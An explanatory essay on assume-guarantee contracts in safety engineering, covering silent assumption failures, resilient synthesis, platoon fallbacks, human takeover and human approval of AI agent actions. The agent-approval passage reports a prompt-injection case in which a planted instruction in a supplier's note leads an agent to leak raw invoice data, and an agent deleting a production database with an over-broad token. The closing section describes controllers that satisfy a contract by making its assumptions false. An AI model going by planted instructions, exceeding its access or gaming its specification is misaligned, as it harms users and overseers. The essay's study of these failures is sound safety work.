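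A false alarm about safety can also come from a correct report that an assumption has failed. When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. Both systems had assumptions chosen to track real danger closely. Assumptions less closely tied to danger would produce more false alarms, which users learn to ignore.

The independence condition matters most when a system is safe as long as either of two components works. Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a confidence of 0.9, and needs only one of them to be safe. If their failures are independent, the combined confidence is 0.99. If both fail only in thick fog, the combined confidence is 0.9, and the chance of failure is ten times as high. Ruchkin and colleagues found the condition approximately true in their two simulations, but note that assuming it may overstate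 confidence when violations share a cause.

Calibration also requires a record of when the assumption was true, which a simulator provides. But somebody would have to judge afterwards whether each real driver had been attentive, probably from how quickly they reacted, so the monitor's output would mean only that the driver is likely to react quickly.

### How an assumption fails without anyone noticing

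Silent failures like the handbrake's can come about in four ways:

| Route | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nobody had written down the limit on horizontal velocity that the reused Ariane software needed | Searching for unstated assumptions |
| No observable sign | Engine speed rises in the same way for a driver's foot and for a compressor | Adding a sensor, or doing without the assumption |
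| A sign that comes too late | The car ahead has stronger brakes than the designer assumed | Assuming less, and keeping a larger gap |
| A monitor that shares the failed assumption | A fast clock makes late messages look punctual | An independent measurement |

In the third case, the system eventually detects the failure. But the designer's belief about the car ahead had been false since that car pulled in front, perhaps an hour earlier, and the monitor had correctly reported no violation throughout that time.

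The fourth is the hardest to spot because the monitor exists and appears to work. Its log contains no alarms, just like the log of a healthy system. The faulty clock would show up if the cruise controller also timed a round trip, by sending a message and waiting for the reply, since this uses only its own clock. A round trip that takes 300 ms proves that at least one of the two messages, or the other device's handling of them, was slow, but not which. Somebody would also have to suspect the clocks to add this check.

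## What is still guaranteed when an assumption fails?

A user who hears an alarm knows that an assumption has failed, but a plain contract then guarantees nothing further about the component's behavior. Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, calls this lack of a guarantee a major drawback of assume-guarantee contracts. No sensible engineer would design a cruise controller that speeds up after one late message, but a synthesis tool works only from the formula and can produce any behavior the formula allows.

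*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a controller that receives two kinds of request and must grant every request, but may never grant both kinds at once. Its designer therefore assumes that the two kinds never arrive together. If they arrive together even once, the controller can ignore every later request and still satisfy its specification. A synthesis tool that minimizes circuit size may well produce such a controller.

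Their other example is a flight control system that guarantees its response times as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a synthesised system could stop serving all the planes and still satisfy the specification. It would be far better to ignore the extra plane or respond to every plane slightly late, and some groups of 101 planes might need no reduction in service.

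### Scoring the outcomes

Scoring each possible outcome, as Bloem and colleagues do, shows the fault. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

| Outcome | Standard reading | Resilient reading | Cooperative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption holds, guarantee fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
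| Assumption fails, guarantee fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the standard reading, a system that serves all 101 planes scores the same as one that serves none. On the resilient reading the first scores higher, so the tool favors systems that keep the planes moving. The cooperative reading suits an environment of other components that the designers also want to work. A failed assumption is then a fault in their own system, and the worst outcome is that both the component and its environment fail.

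Failure is all or nothing in these scores, so serving one plane a minute late counts the same as abandoning 101 planes. Bloem and colleagues therefore also describe scores that change gradually with the size of the violation.

"How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis" sets four goals for a controller. It should be correct, which is the standard requirement. It should not be lazy, so it should meet its guarantees as well as it can in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption has failed. It should never give up, even when the environment is able to defeat it, because the environment may not take the actions that would do so. And it should cooperate by allowing or helping the environment to meet the assumption, whereas some controllers force the violation themselves.

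A controller that stops trying is lazy if it could have secured the result, and gives up if it could not. If every plane declared an emergency at once, perhaps no system could handle more than 100. But planes almost never do that, so a system that keeps trying will usually handle more. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against the four goals, and none met them all.

### Tolerating some violations

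On the plain reading of a contract, a late message in the afternoon excuses a near-collision that morning. The mildest repair is to take the order of events into account. The usual algorithm for GR(1) specifications does this by requiring the component to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. After that, the component is no longer bound by its guarantees.

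Other methods keep the whole guarantee and enlarge the set of environments in which it holds. One weakens the safety assumptions as far as possible while a controller still exists. The resulting assumptions can be much more detailed than any a person would write. For example, they can allow longer delays whenever the gap is already wide.

Another method produces a k-resilient controller, which meets its guarantees in full if at most k violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. Suppose a cruise controller can tolerate two late messages and then needs one second of punctual messages to restore its position. With k = 2, its guarantee survives two late messages, a clean second and two more late messages. The contract does not cover three late messages in a row. A specification may contain several assumptions, and tolerating more violations of one can mean tolerating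 fewer of another. The tool then gives the designer every combination of tolerances that cannot be improved for one assumption without being made worse for another.

Engineers can also add recovery transitions to a finished controller. These respond to violations in a way that leaves the controller able to meet all its guarantees once the assumptions hold again. This is less thorough than k-resilience because the controller's normal behaviour stays the same, whereas a k-resilient controller's normal moves also account for possible violations.

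Once the violations exceed what these controllers tolerate, the contract again requires nothing. Robust synthesis instead limits how much of the guarantee the component may lose. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012), finitely many violations of the safety assumptions may cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. This rules out a controller that ignores all requests after one clash, but still allows one that ignores the next thousand. A stricter method minimises the ratio of steps in which the guarantee fails to steps in which the assumption fails. A controller that drops one request at each clash and then carries on has a ratio of 1.

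Robust synthesis still plans for the worst environment. For systems that should never give up, researchers have proposed choosing a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment the other succeeds against, and at least one more. The payroll program cannot force a bank to credit its orders, but resubmitting them dominates doing nothing, since some banks will eventually credit them.

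### Writing the fallback into the contract

A designer can also state in advance what the component guarantees under worse conditions. In *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues separate strong contracts from weak ones so that firms can reuse a component in different systems. The strong contract (A, G) must hold in every system that uses the component. Each weak contract (B, H) guarantees H only if both A and B hold.

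Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser, in *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, apply this while the system runs. A platoon is a line of cars that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The strong contract assumes that no car can brake harder than 8 m/s² and that a working car can brake at 5 m/s² or more. It guarantees that a car always stays more than 2 m from the one in front. The weak contracts cover the spacing in each mode:

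- In platoon mode, where a car hears from both the leader and the car in front, it recognises braking ahead within 30 ms and keeps more than 20 m.
- If it loses the leader but still hears the car in front, it switches mode within 10 ms. It then recognises braking within 60 ms and keeps more than 30 m.
- If it loses both, it falls back on its own distance sensor and keeps a longer gap still.

The loss of the radio therefore costs the platoon its close spacing but should not cost it the 2 m.

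Sljivo and colleagues did not prove these guarantees, but tested them in simulation and tried the design on one-eighth-scale model cars. A proof would have helped, because a 20 m gap is not always enough. At 25 m/s, a car that needs 30 ms to react and brakes at 5 m/s² takes 63.3 m to stop, while a car ahead braking at 8 m/s² takes 39.1 m, so the gap must be at least 24.2 m. In this worst case the guarantee holds only up to about 77 km/h, and none of the published assumptions, which are simplified examples, mentions speed.

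*Contracts of Reactivity* (Phan-Minh and Murray, 2019) proposes a more general form. Its example is a car park run by robot valets, whose contract assumes that every valet works at a certain speed. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its valet, the contract allows all the other valets to abandon their work. Weakening the assumption to cover the slowest conceivable valet would avoid this, but then the shortest waiting time the car park could guarantee would be very long.

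Joining several ordinary contracts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the payroll program has one contract for a bank that works normally (A₁) and another for a bank that is down, in which case it pays through an agency (A₂). Each assumption describes a whole run. If the bank works until June and then goes down, the run belongs to neither A₁ nor A₂, so the program owes nothing for it. A contract of reactivity has four parts instead of two:

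(𝒜, 𝒢, Γ, R)

𝒜 is a set of assumptions and 𝒢 is a set of guarantees. Γ lists the sequences in which the assumptions may replace one another, such as A₁, then A₂, then A₁ again. R pairs the assumptions in each sequence with the guarantees the component must then provide, and the component must switch guarantees as soon as the assumption changes.

The definition requires that no two assumptions in 𝒜 share a possible first state. Otherwise, the component might be unable to detect which guarantee applies. In the payroll program, a bank about to fail looks just like one about to pay. The designer therefore has to mark the start of A₂ by a visible event, such as an order still uncredited after 24 hours, so the agency receives its instructions a day late.

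Phan-Minh and Murray also compute which guarantees are possible under which conditions. In their simulation, two robots move a crate between three islands while bridges and buttons may stop working. They listed 72 situations and 7 guarantees and checked all 504 pairs in about 40 minutes on a laptop. They then sorted the 72 situations into 9 groups that differ in what the robots can achieve.

### A contract that adapts by degrees

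The 100 ms limit on message delay is a case where listing situations works badly, because there is a continuous range between a message that is slightly late and one that never arrives. For the cruise controller introduced earlier, Kang and colleagues therefore add a third element to the contract, a weakening operator ω, which maps the size of a violation to the largest permitted loss of guarantee. They measure both sizes by the robustness value. If the delay is 100 + x ms, the value of the assumption is −x, and the contract requires

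robustness of G ≥ −ω(x)

If ω(x) = 0, the component must meet its guarantee in full despite the violation. If ω(x) = ∞, it need not guarantee anything, as in a plain contract.

The guarantee's two clauses require a time to collision of at least 3 s and a gap that keeps returning to 20 m or less. After a late message, the car's information about the vehicle ahead is out of date, so it should keep a longer gap. The intended rule, ω(x) = y, lets the gap grow to 20 + y metres but keeps the 3 s limit. The formula above does not enforce that limit by itself, because the value of the whole guarantee is the smaller of the two clauses' values. A permitted loss of 2 would allow a time to collision of 1 s just as it would allow a gap of 22 m. Kang and colleagues therefore add the constraint that the estimated time to collision must not fall below 3 s.

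In their example, the delay rises to 500 ms, which is 400 ms too long, and the calculated gap is 22 m. They don't give the speeds, but the result is nearly the same if the car is closing at 3.5 m/s when the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 8 m/s², and the car learns of this 0.4 s later than it should. By then it is closing at 6.7 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 2 m. A time to collision of 3 s now requires 20.1 m, so the car must have started about 22.1 m behind.

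While the system runs, a monitor measures x and a solver looks for the smallest y that satisfies the constraints, along with a series of acceleration commands. When the delay returns to normal, so does the gap. A test in CARLA, a driving simulator, used a simpler safety clause that required a gap of at least 5 m. A leading car set off from rest along a 244 m path with a target speed of 35 m/s, and the sensor readings reached the following car 3, 7, 10 or 12 samples late. The following car avoided a collision at every delay with adaptation, but had one collision and one near-collision without it. The collision happened at 7 samples according to the paper's text, but at 10 according to its plots.

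This result comes from one scenario with four delays, so it shows only that the method can work. The solver took about 80 ms on average and failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew. When it failed, the controller went back to its original gap, so the adaptation was least dependable at the longest delays, where the car most needed it.

### When nothing detects the failure

The fallback guarantees in weak contracts, contracts of reactivity and adaptive contracts take effect only if the system detects that an assumption has failed. A platoon car changes mode when a timeout or failed check reveals a fault, and the adaptive cruise controller widens its gap when its monitor measures a delay.

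No fallback can help when a component cannot detect from its readings that assumption A has failed. If a run that violates A gives the component exactly the same readings as a run that satisfies A, the component must behave the same way in both. Whatever it still achieves in the violating run comes from its normal behaviour.

Suppose again that the sender's clock runs fast, this time by 400 ms. The monitor then reports no violation for a message that takes 500 ms, so the car stays 20 m behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle brakes as before, the gap is 18 m and the closing speed is 6.7 m/s when the message arrives. The time to collision is 2.7 s, which breaks the guarantee that the adaptive contract was designed to protect.

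A car that always kept a gap of 22.1 m would have been safe. A built-in margin like this is a precaution that a component takes all the time. In terms of contracts, it means a weaker assumption (delays of up to 500 ms) and a weaker guarantee (a gap that keeps returning to 22.1 m). With cars 5 m long at 25 m/s, the lane would always carry about 8% fewer of them, while the adaptive car gives up space only when the network is slow. However, the margin doesn't depend on the cause of the trouble. Two extra metres also help if the car's own sensor is slow or its brakes are worn, and a monitor of message delay would detect neither problem.

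Some of the repairs described above include margins. A k-resilient controller does so to the extent that it changes its normal moves. *Synthesizing optimally resilient controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2019) studies strategies that withstand as many disturbances as possible, including ones that the model leaves out. In the island simulation, a designer can ask for a strategy that survives the failure of a particular button. The resulting strategy never allows both robots on the home island at once, presumably because they might then be unable to open the bridge. The robots follow this rule even while every button works, so it protects them if the button fails and nobody notices, although they will need to discover the failure before they can continue their work.

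In *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) calculate the largest disturbance each part of a system can tolerate from its neighbours while still meeting its own specification. That limit becomes the part's assumption about its neighbours. Suppose that two adjoining rooms must each stay within 2° of a target temperature. Every minute, a room keeps half of its own deviation and gains a quarter of its neighbour's. A room that is 2° off can tolerate a disturbance of 1°, and a neighbour within its own limits adds at most 0.5°, so both contracts hold with a margin of 0.5°.

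If three-quarters of the neighbour's deviation came through the wall, the neighbour could add 1.5°. The method would then require the neighbour to stay within 1.33°, which would lower the disturbance it could tolerate to 0.67°. The first room would then have to stay within 0.89°, and the limits would keep shrinking towards zero, so no contract of this kind exists. Monir and colleagues prove that when the procedure for two parts finishes, its assumptions are the largest possible among those that set a single limit on the size of the disturbance in every direction. The design fixes these limits in advance, so the system doesn't need to detect violations as long as the disturbance stays within them.

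### How large is a violation by a bank?

Both the weakening operator and the method of Monir and colleagues only work if the size of a violation can be expressed as a number. This is possible for delays and temperatures, and for some failures by people and institutions, such as a driver who takes 12 s to respond instead of 10 or a bank that credits an order two days late. But there is no obvious number for a bank that freezes an account or changes what it means by "credited". For the purchasing agent, a seller's message that differs from an honest quote by one word may do more harm than a completely garbled one.

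Counting violations is simpler but can mislead. A bank that credits thirty orders an hour late commits thirty violations and does little harm, while a bank that closes the account may commit only one and do much more. Counting also fails for liveness assumptions, because their violation cannot be observed at any particular moment. Bloem and colleagues question whether a single number can express how desirable a system is, and suggest that comparing systems by dominance may be more natural.

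I think this objection rules out graded contracts for most human and institutional conduct, but not fallbacks in general. Contracts of reactivity need only a list of situations, such as "account frozen", and a guarantee for each. But the list must be complete, because if the assumptions change in a way that Γ does not include, any behaviour from the component satisfies the definition, as it would with a plain contract.

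A margin can be built in without measuring the violation or listing every possible one. The payroll program can always submit its orders three days early, and the company can keep a month's wages at a second bank. The small program that blocks the purchasing agent's orders above a spending limit is also a margin. Its guarantee is much weaker than receiving the right parts at the right price, but it assumes nothing about the seller, so it still holds under a deception that nobody has discovered.

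### What the fallback assumes

Like the backup controllers in the previous section, a fallback mode may rely on the thing that has failed. One of the published platoon contracts has such a fallback, perhaps by mistake. If a car's distance sensor fails while the car is following the one ahead by radio, the contract switches it to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies on that sensor.

Changing modes also takes time. A platoon car that loses the leader's signal must widen its gap from 20 m to 30 m. It can change its target within 10 ms, but if it drops back at 2 m/s, it needs 5 s to reach the new distance. Until then it relies on slower information, and the new mode's guarantee of a 30 m gap does not hold. Sljivo and colleagues treat this interval as itself hazardous, because the car ahead might brake during it. They want engineers to estimate how often these intervals occur and how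 long they last, and compare the result with the accepted rate of hazards.

The chain of fallbacks also has to end. If the distance sensor fails in ordinary cruise control, the car asks its driver to take over, which assumes that the driver can do so in time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows carefully to a standstill. Sljivo and colleagues class the standstill as hazardous too, and their design has no further fallback.

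## Can a design assume that a person will take over in time?

When a platoon car lost its last sensor, the contract had it ask the driver to take over. Many designs rely on the same step, known as takeover, in which a person resumes control or steps in to decide when the automation reaches its limits. Written as a formula, the assumption is

□(request → ◇[0, T] in control)

where "in control" means that a competent person has understood the situation and is acting on it. T is the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment when the automation can no longer cope.

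The person has to notice the request, work out what is wrong and have the skill to respond. All of this has to fit into the budget:

t_notice + t_diagnose + t_act ≤ T

The person also has to be available, which means awake, present and not already dealing with something else.

The formula also depends on the component. The component has to recognise its limit T seconds ahead, and at 120 km/h a budget of 10 s means seeing the problem 333 m away. It also has to issue the request. If the automation fails without asking for help, the formula is true whatever the person does, because it requires something only after a request. What the guarantee needs is the stronger assumption

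□(failure → ◇[0, T] in control)

Boeing made an assumption of this kind about the pilots of the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either one of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

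The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists what Boeing assumed pilots would do if MCAS acted by mistake. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and follow procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

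In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time to a mistaken activation at full strength, so it classed such an activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so the assumption about pilots helped to set those requirements.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the tests covered only the response to this movement, not the faulty sensor reading that might cause it. On a real flight, that reading would also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall.

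Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta in October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The stick shaker started during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, the automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the difference between the sensors was 59°. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser and seem to have used them, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

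A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault and the same alerts. After several nose-down movements they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain cut power to the electric trim. He restored it, the problem came back, and he cut the power again for the rest of the flight. A takeover was therefore possible, but the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

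The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that, wherever Boeing and other manufacturers of large aircraft had assumed an immediate and correct response to a failure, the FAA require them to consider every alert that could accompany the failure and to limit the harm if pilots act differently. In contract terms, limiting that harm means weakening the assumption. The NTSB also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

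### How long do drivers take?

Researchers have measured takeover far more often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected mean takeover times from 129 studies. Comparisons within studies, comparisons between studies, and a statistical model combining the two all showed that drivers take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request includes a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that the results may underestimate how long a driver needs when their last request was months ago.

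*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It reports that in an earlier analysis, the mean takeover times of individual studies ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. Most researchers use simulators, and results from real cars can differ substantially. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 s, probably because these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road. That figure is little help in predicting how an owner watching a film will respond.

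The takeover times in these studies also don't show when a driver has regained control. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time until the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2° or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. A driver can do either before understanding the situation. In the studies that the team could compare, the average takeover time was 2.65 s, but researchers recommended time budgets that allowed an average of 6 s more.

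Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 s. Many experiments use 7 s, although one of the first found that drivers given 7 s understood the situation poorly. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, they took 2.07 s on average with a budget of 3 s and 3.47 s with a budget of 11 s. A designer therefore can't measure takeover time once and then choose T, because T affects the measurement. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, but such predictions are still at the research stage.

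### The slow tail

Takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average, and whether the assumption holds depends on that minority.

Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 s and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then 3.4 s and the standard deviation 1.8 s. These figures are invented, but one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues found a mean of 3.6 s and a standard deviation of 1.8 s for young drivers who had been reading. With the invented figures, about 8% of drivers would miss a budget of 6 s, even though it is nearly twice the mean, because 6 s is only ln(6/3)/0.5, or 1.39, standard deviations above the median on the log scale.

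| Invented group of drivers | Mean | Miss 6 s | Miss 10 s | Miss 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 3 s, log standard deviation 0.5 | 3.4 s | 8% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| Median 2.5 s, log standard deviation 0.8 | 3.4 s | 14% | 4% | 0.5% |
| As in the top row, but 2% are asleep and never respond | 3.4 s for those who respond | 10% | 2.8% | 2% |

All three groups have the same mean, but the share that misses a 10 s budget varies by a factor of five. In the bottom row, a longer budget soon stops helping because the drivers who still miss it are unavailable rather than slow.

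An ordinary experiment could easily miss the difference. With 30 drivers from the group in the top row, there is a 79% chance that all 30 respond within 10 s. But if 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a week, drivers in that group would miss about 800 requests a week, and drivers in the group with the sleepers would miss about 2,800.

### How standards count on the driver

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, turns this assumption into a rating. For each hazard, engineers estimate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how many drivers or other road users could avoid it. They call this last estimate controllability. Together the three determine how rigorous the development has to be, on a scale from A to D. For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation,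 the results are:

| Controllability class | People able to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | fewer than 90% | D |

The target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at level C. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 lowers it from level D to level C, which allows these failures to happen ten times as often. This is justified if at least nine drivers in ten can cope, because the rate of harm then stays about the same. If only half can, the rate of harm is five times as high as intended.

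The evidence for the class can be weak. The standard accepts 20 successes from 20 drivers as support for C2, but this result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers can cope. Showing that at least 99% can cope, with the same confidence, would take 299 drivers without a failure, and the standard acknowledges that a test for C1 may not be feasible.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, relies less on the driver. The system must check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The regulation gives T a value and adds an automated fallback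 for drivers who miss it. The signs of availability show that a driver is awake, but an awake driver may still be absorbed in a film.

### Why better automation makes takeover harder

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the cases the designers could not foresee. Operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill to do it. They also lose track of the state of the process and need time to work it out when they take over.

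Having a person watch for the moment to step in doesn't ensure that they will take over in time. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

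Suppose that a car reaches its limits once in 100 hours and its drivers miss 1% of takeovers, which is one missed takeover in 10,000 hours. The manufacturer improves the car so that it reaches its limits once in 10,000 hours, but drivers are now out of practice and miss 10%. That is one missed takeover in 100,000 hours. The better car is still safer, by a factor of 10 and not the factor of 100 that its designers would calculate if they assumed that drivers had stayed the same. (Other ways in which a system changes the people around it come up in the next section.)

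*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fatal case that fits the argument. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his last, 41-minute trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car gave seven visual and six audible warnings before it drove under a lorry crossing the road. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a person can receive repeated warnings without resuming the role the design assigned him.

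### When many vehicles ask at once

A driverless taxi may carry nobody who can take over, so its operator may have control room staff who help vehicles remotely. Each vehicle then depends on one of them being free.

Suppose ten people support 500 vehicles, each of which requests help once every two hours and needs a minute of attention. On average only about four of the ten people are busy, and if the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula shows that about 1% of requests have to wait. Now suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights in a district, and 300 vehicles request help in the same minute. The ten people can handle ten vehicles a minute, so the last vehicle waits almost half an hour. A year of prompt answers on ordinary days would have given no warning, because those requests had no common cause. The assumption about takeover has to cover the whole fleet together,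 and a trial with a few vehicles cannot test that.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write code, send messages or buy things often pause and ask a person to approve an action. The agent waits for an answer, so time is less of a problem, and the assumption becomes

□(unsafe action proposed → person refuses it)

Three recent experiments measured how often this assumption holds. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four displays. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports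 a test in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests.

| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Unsafe or excessive actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description of the action | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Combined effect of the action and earlier steps | 24% |
| Yan | A request for each action | 40% |
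| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary ones | 86% |

In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the test when it replaced most of these requests with an automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block each action. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. But planting dangerous commands measures how often people refuse them, which can't be worked out from usage figures alone. For example, Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests, and a perfectly careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were safe.

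The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests why people approve unsafe actions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the reviewer no sign of a problem. As with the 737 MAX, the difficulty is in diagnosing what has gone wrong. Reviewers who saw the full history in order approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and those who saw its combined effect approved 24.2%. This difference could be due to chance. Both groups took at least twice as long over each decision as reviewers who saw the short description.

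People can also set rules in advance, but this didn't help in Yan's study. Participants could choose to allow each kind of action, forbid it or be asked about it, and they chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, more than when people approved every action separately. Of the 148 that went ahead, a person had approved 133.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review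 when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the action had gone ahead on automatic approval. Some users choose this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

If there is no request, a person has to notice the problem while the agent is working. Wang and colleagues classified 695 documented incidents with AI systems. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved systems working with high autonomy. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the system or hand the problem to a person and failed. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, while the median reviewer in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 16 seconds to answer even the simplest prompt. The incidents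 come from public databases, so these counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions address noticing, diagnosis and skill, but they set no time limit for taking over and require no measured rate of success. A system could therefore comply by making takeover possible, but a contract that relies on takeover also needs it to happen.

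### The person as one layer

People should still have the chance to step in, mainly because they can react to things the designers left out. The driver whose handbrake releases because of the air conditioning can feel the car roll and press the brake pedal, and the earlier Lion Air crew saved their aircraft after a failure that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced.

People also do better when they get fewer, more meaningful questions. Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of that difference must come from disagreements about approach rather than danger, but it does show that users read the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

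A designer should, however, give the person only as much credit as the measurements support. In the experiments above, people let through between 24% and 86% of unsafe actions. They therefore reduced the number of unsafe actions by a factor of about 1.2 to 4, compared with a factor of 10 for class C2 in ISO 26262.

The credit also depends on what the other layers miss. Anthropic's classifier failed to block 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, although they refused 14% of all the commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize as dangerous too.

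Other layers can also reduce what the person has to do. The agent that deleted the database was using an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete production data. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react in nine seconds.

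## What if the system itself makes its assumptions false?

A cruise controller's acceleration commands have no effect on the car's internal network, so the controller's assumption about message delay is true or false whatever the controller does. Other assumptions are endogenous, meaning that their truth depends on what the component does. For example, a driver whose car rarely asks for help gets out of practice, so the car's reliability makes a timely takeover less likely.

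An endogenous assumption A can fail because a controller gains by breaking it. A plain contract requires nothing of the system when A is false, so a synthesis tool can produce a controller that satisfies the contract by making A false. The assumption can also fail as a side effect, when people and organisations change their behaviour in response to a system that is working as intended.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

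Bloem and colleagues give the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the reasonable assumption that none of the players gets injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes. (Two Italian coaches did attack their own players, in 2012 and 2013, though most likely for other reasons.)

A synthesised system can do the same. Suppose that a system answers requests under this contract:

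A: □◇request, and no second request before a grant

G: □(request → grant at the next step)

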